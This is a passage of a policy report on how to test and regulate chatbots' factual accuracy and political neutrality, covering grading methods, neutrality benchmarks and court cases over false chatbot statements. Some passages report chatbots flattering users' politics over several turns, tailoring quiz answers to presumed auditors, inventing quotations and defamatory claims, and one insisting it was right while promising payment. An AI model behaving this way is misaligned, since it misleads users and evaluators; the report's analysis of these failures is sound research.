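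Other questions have a clear answer that changes over time. Journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, a count that changed as reports came in. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, and a law would need the same rule. Some outdated answers would still count as wrong under that rule. For example, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same reply, that he had died on 21 April.

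Answers to disputed questions also contain details that anyone can check. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third. An inspector could compare all three with the cited articles without taking a side in the strike. A ban on invented quotations would therefore be much easier to enforce than a general ban on misleading answers.

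### Who should grade the answers

Human graders can notice a misleading omission, but they are slow and expensive. Most organisations willing to pay for them also have an interest in the outcome. This is obvious when an AI company grades its own chatbot, but it is also true of the broadcasters and NewsGuard.

AI graders are cheaper than human ones but make errors of their own. Peters and colleagues used three smaller models as judges and took the majority verdict, without human checks. When assessing whether answers had softened a party's language, one judge passed 83% of them and another passed 91%. If a law set the pass mark at 85%, a company's compliance could depend on which judge the regulator used. The scoring also gave a minor unsupported detail the same weight as an invented central argument, though the invented argument would mislead a voter far more.

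Questions with fixed answers take less judgement to score, but companies could train their models on the public ones. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that any company has gained from such training. Companies would have a stronger reason to try it if a failing score kept a product off the market.

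A regulator could combine several of these methods, using private questions to test settled facts and at least two independent people to grade answers that need judgement. It should also publish how often the graders disagree, because if two experts differ on a fifth of the answers, a company that misses the standard by one percentage point has not clearly failed.

### How quickly results go out of date

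By the time the BBC and EBU published their results in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model they tested in the free version of ChatGPT. Chatbots also changed between the two rounds of the BBC's own tests, and the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the second round used free versions, while the first mostly used paid ones.

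Old figures can remain in use for a long time. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's July 2026 demand for enforceable accountability, still relies on the 45% figure from the 2025 study. The EBU and its members want to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

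Artificial Analysis' scores changed even faster. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the company launched its test in November 2025, the best of 40 models had a net score of 13, and only four scored above zero. A year later the best score was 67, although the company had removed questions that had become too easy. A legal minimum based on the 2025 results would soon have been far too low.

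Answers can also get worse when the web changes, even if the model stays the same. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *The Washington Post*'s findings on the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site that one man designed to influence chatbots' election answers. Copilot cited it in 75% of its answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on established guides from non-profit groups but was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief by the newspaper's second round of tests, so a certificate based on the first round would have missed the change.

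A company can also change its product partway through a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links in February 2026, while the group was still collecting answers about voting. The change seemed to affect election questions more than others. Such a switch would result in fewer false statements, but users would have to find the answers themselves.

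### Would a duty of care with testing work better?

A duty of care would require a company to test its chatbot on the kinds of questions people ask, keep the results and correct serious failures, but not to reach a fixed score. The company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the system prompt or the search system, and at regular intervals in between because the web changes too.

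This would handle the choice between Model A and Model B better than a single pass mark. A company could make its chatbot decline to answer questions about medicine doses but let it guess about old films, as long as it told users when it was guessing. The company would also have to count needless refusals in its test records.

States United examined nearly 1,000 answers about elections in six US states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI in 55.6%. Given these results, a careful company could make its chatbot link to the official site whenever someone asks how to vote. A regulator could check for the link without judging any political question.

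Showing who owns a local news site would be similar, though ownership can be hard to trace. Deciding which sites to call partisan would take much more judgement, and a regulator that adopted NewsGuard's list would hand that decision to a company that sells ratings.

Testing requirements also have weaknesses, because a company could choose easy questions, or find serious errors and not fix them. The BBC and EBU have published a toolkit that classifies the mistakes chatbots make with news, which a regulator could use as a starting checklist. But it reflects what broadcasters care about and would need additions for subjects such as medicine.

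A court would also have to decide how many errors are too many. Evans and colleagues proposed a negligence standard that would compare a chatbot with its competitors, but this works badly when all of them have the same fault. All four chatbots in the broadcasters' study had significant inaccuracies in about a fifth of their answers, so each company could have argued that its chatbot was about as accurate as the other three.

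A regulator could avoid this by setting some of the test questions itself and fixing minimum scores in a few areas where the right answer is settled and a wrong one is dangerous, such as voting deadlines and the doses printed on medicine labels. For these questions, the regulator could also limit how often a chatbot declines to answer without directing the user to the official website or the label.

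## Whether political neutrality can be defined and tested

A tester can check a chatbot's answer about a voting deadline against the official date, but there is no agreed standard for a neutral account of abortion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that training data, algorithms and users all introduce biases, and that neutrality is subjective. They think companies can only approximate it. An approximation might be good enough for a law, as it is for British broadcasting, if people could agree on what to measure.

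Testers have looked at how a model answers political questionnaires, whether it helps the left and the right equally, whether readers on opposing sides approve of its answers equally, and which parties and sources it mentions. These measures often give conflicting results for the same model.

### Political questionnaires

The simplest way to test neutrality is to give a model a political quiz and call it neutral if it scores in the middle. Most models score left of centre. But Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that the quizzes may be badly calibrated, in which case a middle score would not indicate a centrist position. Few people use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questionnaires, either. Rozado therefore added other measures, such as comparing models' language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

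Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models partly adapt their quiz answers to the presumed views of the person giving the test. A left-leaning score may therefore partly reflect the model's assumptions about political researchers.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared the political leanings of AI models on a questionnaire with their leanings in real referendums. Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left and least with the right-wing SVP. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini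 refused almost every time, and the other eight agreed most with parties in the centre.

On Smartvote, these models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with them 22 points less. Grok voted no 45 times out of 48 and a Mistral model 40 times, on both left-wing and right-wing proposals, so both seemed biased against change of any kind.

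Eight models is a small sample, and part of the shift comes from replacing Smartvote's four-point scale with a yes-or-no answer. The models may also have memorized some results, since GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 votes. Even so, a regulator who relied on Smartvote alone would have reported a left-wing bias that mostly disappeared when the same models were asked about actual proposals.

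### Matching requests and the companies' own tests

A second approach is to test whether a chatbot serves both sides equally well, even if it has political leanings. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of Democratic health policy, and the other for one in favour of Republican health policy. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three careful paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

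In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also counted refusals and measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged it most often, in 46% of its answers.

OpenAI looks for faults in single answers instead. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

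- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve space
- refusing without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says bias is about 30% lower in GPT-5. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

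OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If about 4% of them are political, as in the public collections that Zu studied, up to about one political answer in 400 could show signs of bias. That rate is still low, but the estimate depends on OpenAI's own grader and definition of bias.

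Both companies have a stake in the results. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that they published them within weeks of each other, while President Trump was attacking "woke AI". Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts, and it admits that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. It did publish its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

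Using a model as the grader creates another problem, since a second model may agree with its grades only because both share a blind spot. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude's on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex.

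Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) have since applied a version of the method to 12,318 pairs of passages from 11 models in *Clash of Languages*. Their chosen grader marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. When graders from three developers marked the same pairs, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and the top model in Anthropic's test.

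Anthropic still reported on political even-handedness in a June 2026 document on its models' safety. Its 2025 test covered mainly American politics and stopped after one answer, and OpenAI's test left out web search. A test that stops after one answer can miss changes that develop during a conversation. In *AI Pandering*, language models posed as users who revealed their politics only indirectly. Over several turns, chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. A chatbot that flattered left-wing and right-wing users equally could score very well on matched requests while misleading both groups.

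### Approval from both camps

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one that gets the most approval from readers on both sides while keeping that approval equal. To find it, they first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, called the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

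The average scores for two kinds of GPT-5.4 answer show how this works. The researchers told the model to write a short paragraph for each side for the first kind, and gave it no special instructions for the second. The two averages are treated here as if they were scores for two answers to one question.

| Answer | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
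| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Both answers pass the first step because the two-sided answer scores 0.08 higher than the default among conservatives but 0.03 lower among liberals. The two-sided answer then wins because the gap between its scores from the two groups is smaller. Grok's default answer, with scores of 0.60 and 0.61, has the same gap of 0.01, but it fails the first step because both groups prefer the two-sided answer. The first step therefore prevents a chatbot from winning with a response that both groups rate equally low, such as a refusal to answer.

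Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Every participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

On all 20 issues, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both liberals and conservatives. The two-sided answer was the most neutral by the researchers' measure on 60% of issues, and no other type was the most neutral on more than 15%. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more, though most of them pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and hate speech. Approval fell when the question was politically charged.

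Approval was broad but lukewarm, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means that a reader neither approves nor disapproves and 0.75 means that the reader agrees with the statement "I approve of this AI response". On average, readers' approval was less than 10% lower for a two-sided answer than for one that took their side, but it was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on police funding. Some people object to hearing the other side at all, such as the participant who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

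A simpler version of the test might be easier to pass. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, readers judge whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may also represent others. An opponent of abortion could judge an answer fair and still dislike it.

Comparing these results with Anthropic's gives a rough idea of how much the choice of test matters. The two studies tested different versions of most models, but both included Llama 4 Maverick.

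| Company's model | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Conservative and liberal approval of default answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 97% | 0.62 and 0.69 |
| xAI's Grok | 96% | 0.60 and 0.61 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 94–95% | 0.64 and 0.70 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 89% | 0.60 and 0.72 |
| Meta's Llama | 66% | 0.59 and 0.70 |

GPT and Llama score worst for balance on both tests, which is some reason to trust the overall results. But Llama's score for even-handedness is very poor, while the gap in approval between the two political camps is no worse for Llama than for GPT. Grok is nearly perfect on even-handedness and has the most balanced approval, but neither camp likes its answers much.

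### Counting parties and sources

Researchers can also count whom a chatbot mentions or cites. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues sent neutral queries such as "Who should I vote for" to four search engines and to ChatGPT and Copilot before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections.

In Europe, the search engines mentioned radical-right parties and politicians far more than an even split between political families would predict. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, the radical right got more mentions than all other political families combined. ChatGPT also mentioned it most often, even though models usually lean left on political quizzes. In the United States, 83% of the election issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% when the economy is excluded. The two chatbots were more balanced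 overall, but that finding rests on only 205 answers, compared with about 4,360 pages of search results. On this evidence, a neutrality duty that covered chatbots but not search engines would exempt the less balanced product.

Damião and colleagues compared mentions with past election results, polls and news coverage, as well as with an even split. The choice of baseline matters because a new party that is rising in the polls should get little space if the standard is past results, but plenty if it is polls. The radical right in Europe remained over-represented under these comparisons, which makes the finding more convincing. But counting mentions doesn't show whether they are favourable, since a headline about a party's corruption trial counts as much as one about its victory.

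Scoring citations by political leaning raises a similar difficulty. Damião and colleagues note that raters classify many widely trusted American news outlets as left-leaning. A chatbot that chose outlets for being trusted would therefore look biased, and its developer could improve the score by making it cite less trusted ones. Averages can also hide what individual users see. The chatbots in *AI Pandering* recommended different news sources to users with different politics, so the recommendations could be balanced overall even if no user got a balanced list.

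### The wording and language of the question

Small changes to a test can remove much of the bias it finds. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, summarises a *Washington Post* analysis in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a rerun of the analysis. Removing the newspaper's word limit reduced Claude's share of one-sided answers to 16.7%. Removing the entire system prompt reduced it to 9.3%, and also leaving out fringe questions reduced it to zero. ChatGPT still leaned slightly left.

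The rerun is a fair criticism of the headline result, because a chatbot with room for only one argument has to pick one. But some people ask for short answers, and the answers they get do lean politically.

Amayuelas and colleagues measured the effect of wording and language on a larger scale. They asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, about 74,000 passages in all. Software then placed each neutral passage on a line between the same model's supporting and opposing passages. This shows whether the position of a model's neutral passages changes, but does not label either end of the line as left or right.

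Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for about five times as much as the choice of model. The shift between languages depended on the topic, so no language was consistently closer to one side, and a developer could not correct the shift with one adjustment per language. Some of the language effect may come from translation, because one model translated all the prompts.

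Barmettler found that the language of the question affects some models' answers much more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half. A certificate based on a few English questions would therefore be weak evidence of how a model answers Swiss voters. A useful test needs many wordings of each question in every language it is meant to cover.

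### Separating preferences from standards of evidence

None of these measures distinguishes a biased model from one that favours a side because the evidence does. In *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, on the funding site Manifund, Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock propose to score the two things separately. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how far a model favours certain views, people or institutions. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it handles evidence, which includes recalling facts, testing claims fairly, describing opponents' views accurately and making well-judged forecasts. They combine the two as follows:

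ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose two models have the same preference score of 0.5. The one with an integrity score of 0.9 has a bias of 0.05, while the one with an integrity score of 0.4 has a bias of 0.30. A model with perfect integrity has no bias, however strongly it favours one side.

That makes sense for questions that evidence can settle, but not for questions of value. A model could recall every fact about abortion, make excellent forecasts and still tell each user that abortion should be illegal, and the formula would give it a bias of zero. The formula therefore can't replace a neutrality rule for moral questions.

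The proposal's practical part, the turnabout test, is more useful. Researchers give a model the same material twice and change only the political cues. By 2026 Rozado and Tetlock had run such tests on 30 models. In one group of tasks, the models judged mathematical proofs, computer code, CVs and other mostly non-political work attributed to people on the left or the right. The models slightly favoured the left, and more capable models did so less. In the other group, the evidence itself had a political setting, such as a study whose result helped one side. The models favoured the left more in these tasks, and more capable models were no better. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues helped only partly.

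The first result is easy to interpret, because an author's party has nothing to do with whether a proof is valid. The second is harder, because some of those tasks varied the source of a claim, and a sensible reader may trust one source more than another because of its record. Rozado and Tetlock plan to give people the same tasks, which would show whether models are worse than the humans who might replace them.

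### When neutrality conflicts with accuracy

Two questions show where the definitions go wrong. The answer to "Are humans the main cause of recent global warming?" is clearly yes, but many American conservatives dislike that answer. Whether abortion should be legal depends mainly on values.

| Test of neutrality | Global warming | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Choose the midpoint, which is false | Choose the midpoint or decline |
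| Matching requests | Make an equally strong case that humans are not the main cause | Make equally strong cases for and against |
| Equal approval | Give whichever answer both camps accept most, even if it is vague | Put each side's case in terms its supporters accept |
| Balance of sources | Cite sceptics as often as climate scientists | Cite both sides equally |
| Turnabout test | Say yes, as the evidence requires | Judge studies by one standard, but leave the moral question open |

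Most of these tests work tolerably well for abortion and badly for global warming. Writing a debate speech for the wrong side of a factual question does no harm if the user knows what it is, but a user who asks what the research shows needs an accurate answer. Anthropic's grader checks for similar strength of evidence in both answers, so a model that reported the evidence accurately would score lower on any pair where the evidence favors one side. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid false balance, but the even-handedness score alone can't show whether an uneven pair reflects bias or evidence. Some of the unevenness that Amayuelas and colleagues found on climate change could also reflect either one.

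Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual questions. They expect that their measure would still favour the truth, because each camp would mark down misleading arguments from the other. That depends on how strongly each camp marks them down. Suppose a plain "yes" to a question about warming scores 0.45 with conservatives and 0.80 with liberals, a gap of 0.35, while "Scientists are divided" scores 0.65 with conservatives. The measure would favour this false answer if liberals gave it 0.45, a gap of 0.20, but would favour the true one if they gave the false answer 0.25, a gap of 0.40. Nobody has yet tested which outcome is more likely.

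A rule could avoid the problem by requiring the company to discard every answer that contradicts well-established facts, then look for the fairest of the rest. On global warming, a chatbot could say plainly that humans are the main cause, and add that whether to tax carbon also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm. That answer might win over some conservatives without misleading anyone.

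Participants in Stray and colleagues' study gave two-sided answers very low ratings only 4% of the time, but those who did often complained that the second side did not deserve equal space. This complaint of false balance may be right on questions of fact, but on questions of value it is a reason to write the answer better.

Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether a higher minimum wage is a good idea depends on how many jobs it eliminates, which economists can study, and on how much a lost job matters compared with a pay rise, which they can't settle. A chatbot can report the range of estimates and then explain the disagreement over values. A grader who treated the whole question as factual, or as a matter of opinion, would reward a worse answer.

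### Different countries, different centres

Britain has banned most handguns since the 1990s, and no major party campaigns to lift the ban. A chatbot answer that gave equal space to the arguments for and against allowing handguns would seem ordinary in Texas but strange in Manchester. A company that set one political midpoint for the whole world would be taking sides in most of the countries where it operates.

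Equal approval adapts to this better than a fixed scale, because researchers can survey people in each country about the disputes that matter there. They would still have to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest giving space to positions according to how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions, for example, any like-minded group that makes up a quarter of the population should be represented. This excludes tiny fringe groups but would admit a false belief if enough people held it, so researchers have to check accuracy first here too.

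Surveys on this scale are also expensive. Repeating the American study in all 27 EU countries would take about 200,000 participants, and the results would become more outdated with each new model. The method also wouldn't work in places where people can go to prison for what they tell a pollster.

Parties' official positions are a standard that takes less work to apply in countries with free elections. The test by Peters and colleagues used seven German and eight Dutch parties, so it did not have to group them into two sides. Graders checked whether an answer praised or criticised a party's position, added loaded language or softened the party's own, or presented the party's opinions as facts. The models did well overall, but their performance changed when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A" or asked for answers in English. A regulator could require a company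 to find and fix such differences without deciding where the political centre is.

Countries that share a language can have different politics. Spanish speakers in Madrid, Mexico City and Miami face different parties and disputes, so a chatbot would need to know which country a question concerns. When it can't tell, it could ask or say which country it has assumed.

National governments can therefore require companies to describe political parties accurately, apply the same standard of evidence to each side and give comparable help with comparable requests. They can test compliance by asking chatbots local questions in local languages. Present methods cannot produce a single neutrality score that is valid everywhere.

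## What existing law already requires

Legislatures should know which false chatbot answers people can already sue over before they write a new standard. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing law leaves a gap. Since then, judges in several countries have ruled on cases in which chatbots made up crimes, scams and promises.

### An invented embezzlement

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as having been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial.

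The law professor Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters lost on three separate grounds. First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and knew its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had worked out the accusation was false.

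Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in preventing such errors, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

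A claimant with a better case might overcome all three grounds. The first and third would have been much weaker if an employer had believed the summary and cancelled a contract with Walters. The second would remain a problem because, as Goldman points out, OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim would also be hard to win in England. Claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one person saw the statement and did not believe it. A victim will find it hard to prove how many people saw the falsehood because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, may word its answer differently for each user.

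AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law does not protect AI-generated content.

### Telling the company about the error

Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was likely to accuse him. Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, says by contrast that he repeatedly told Google about its chatbots' false statements. In December 2023, he complained publicly that Google's chatbot, Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist. Google merged Bard into Gemini in early February 2024. Later that month, an employee who had tried to help told him she had failed and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025.

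His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made after those letters, between August and October 2025. The tools allegedly said that he had shot a man in the leg, taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and been accused of raping a minor. Google does not argue that any of this is true.

In Delaware, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Starbuck's two theories of fault are that Google knew about the problem from his complaints and did nothing, and that it built its AI to defame him. He bases the second theory on the AI's own statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The AI also told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

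Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the AI's figure while accusing the same AI of constantly making things up. Adams let both of the AI's statements stand, because a Delaware court considering a motion to dismiss decides only whether the claimant could possibly succeed. But the statements are poor evidence, because a language model is not a reliable source on why its developers trained it as they did, and a very precise number of users is the kind of detail it might invent.

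The theory based on Starbuck's complaints is much stronger, but he still needs clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the AI's output acted with actual malice. Neither side has shown the court his letters, so it is unclear whether they listed the statements he is suing over. Google also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question. The case can now proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. It could also settle, as Starbuck's similar dispute with Meta did in August 2025.

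If Starbuck wins because Google ignored his complaints, American companies will have a strong reason to correct specific falsehoods once someone reports them. That would help well-known people who check what chatbots write about them, but would do little for a job applicant who never learns that an employer asked a chatbot about them.

### German and Chinese rulings

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary shown in response to the search, began with "Yes" and claimed that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. According to the judgment of LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, the publishers traced these claims to a law firm's warning. But the warning was about a different company, as the University of Technology Sydney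 (UTS, 2026) explains.

The publisher and its subsidiary emailed Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. In May, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

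German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why the Munich court did not extend this protection to AI Overviews. An overview makes claims that appear in none of the pages it cites, so the court treated it as Google's own statement. Search engines are also protected because people need them to find their way around the internet, but people can manage without an overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that, in the court's view, Google could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

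Google said in June that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

The publishers won where Walters had lost partly because they asked for a court order to stop the false statements rather than for damages. A German court can grant such an order without proof that the company was careless, whereas proving fault is the hardest part of an American claim. The order does not compensate the victim for business already lost.

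A Hamburg court made a similar order in September 2025. According to heise's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must stop Grok from falsely claiming that the campaign group Campact receives taxpayers' money. Vetrugno also cites rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm, which rest on competition law, and sees all four courts converging on the same answer. That conclusion may be premature because the Munich and Hamburg orders are provisional and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has yet to decide the issue. It could do so in the Hamm case.

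In China, a student sued a chatbot's provider for harm in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the chatbot gave the student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong.

The court held that an AI is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant the student had to prove fault. The company had warned users about the system's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucinations, and the student had not shown actual harm.

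This result is consistent with the German ones. The student wanted compensation for an error that had caused no loss, while the publishers wanted Google to stop calling them fraudsters. A German court might well have rejected the student's claim too.

### The European rule that personal data be accurate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to challenge false statements about themselves. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. People can demand correction of an error as minor as a wrong birthday, without proving that anyone believed it or that it damaged their reputation.

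The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on this basis in April 2024. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain answers, which would also have hidden accurate information about the person.

A second complaint, in March 2025, was more serious. ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Later versions of ChatGPT could search the web and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

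It is not clear whether either complaint has led to a ruling on accuracy. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but mainly for reasons other than accuracy, including how the company justified its use of personal data and checked users' ages. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

The rule is hard to apply to language models because lawmakers wrote it with records in mind. A bank that has the wrong birthday for a customer can find the entry and change it. A language model has no such entry, and Kalai and colleagues show that after its initial training, a model will get many birthdays wrong if each appears only once in its training text. OpenAI can therefore argue that no reasonable step would remove every error. But a company can train its chatbot to decline questions about private individuals unless it has found a reliable source, and a regulator could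 fairly call that a reasonable step.

The GDPR protects only identifiable living people. It would cover a false story about Holmen, but not one about the Munich publishing company or a dead king.

### The mushroom encyclopedia

American courts have long refused to make publishers pay for errors that injure readers. In 1988, two people went foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and ate mushrooms that the book described as safe. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

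*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Tone works for FIRE, an American free speech group that opposes most liability for chatbots' answers. The foragers argued that the book was a defective product, for which a manufacturer can be liable without being careless. The court answered that product liability covers physical things, such as a binding that explodes, and not the ideas in a book. The foragers also argued that Putnam should have checked the facts. The court found that publishers have no such duty, and worried that people would stop writing about risky subjects such as cutting trees or keeping bees.

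Other courts have reasoned similarly in cases about nursing textbooks, a metalsmithing manual and diet advice. Tone defends the rule by arguing that readers can weigh an idea before acting on it, whereas a driver can't inspect the inside of an accelerator. This is convincing for political arguments but much less so for mushroom field guides. People buy those guides because they can't tell which species are poisonous, just as many people ask a chatbot about a symptom because they don't know what it means.

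### Could the new medical suits change this?

Tone cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports Winters' claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

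Lawyers for people like Winters can distinguish the mushroom case in several ways. Putnam bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and sold them in the United States without writing or editing the text, whereas OpenAI built and trained the system that wrote Winters's answers. The court in the mushroom case also distinguished books from technical tools such as aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

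A chatbot's answer is also more personal than a book. The encyclopedia's writers knew nothing about the two foragers, but a chatbot may have a user's age, symptoms and medicines before it gives advice. The law professor Jane Bambauer argued in 2023 that courts would decide whether AI companies owe users a duty of care mainly by looking at the relationship between them. *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of her essay from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, reports that she would start by treating chatbots like search results or mass media. But a specialised medical system could come to resemble a doctor, who owes patients a duty of care.

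Tone compares a chatbot to a stranger. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The court held that the man was not liable for the taunts, because adults can decide for themselves whether to act on what they hear. The comparison is weak where a company encourages people to bring their health questions to its chatbot, because that leads them to expect reliable advice, which nobody expects from a stranger who is taunting them.

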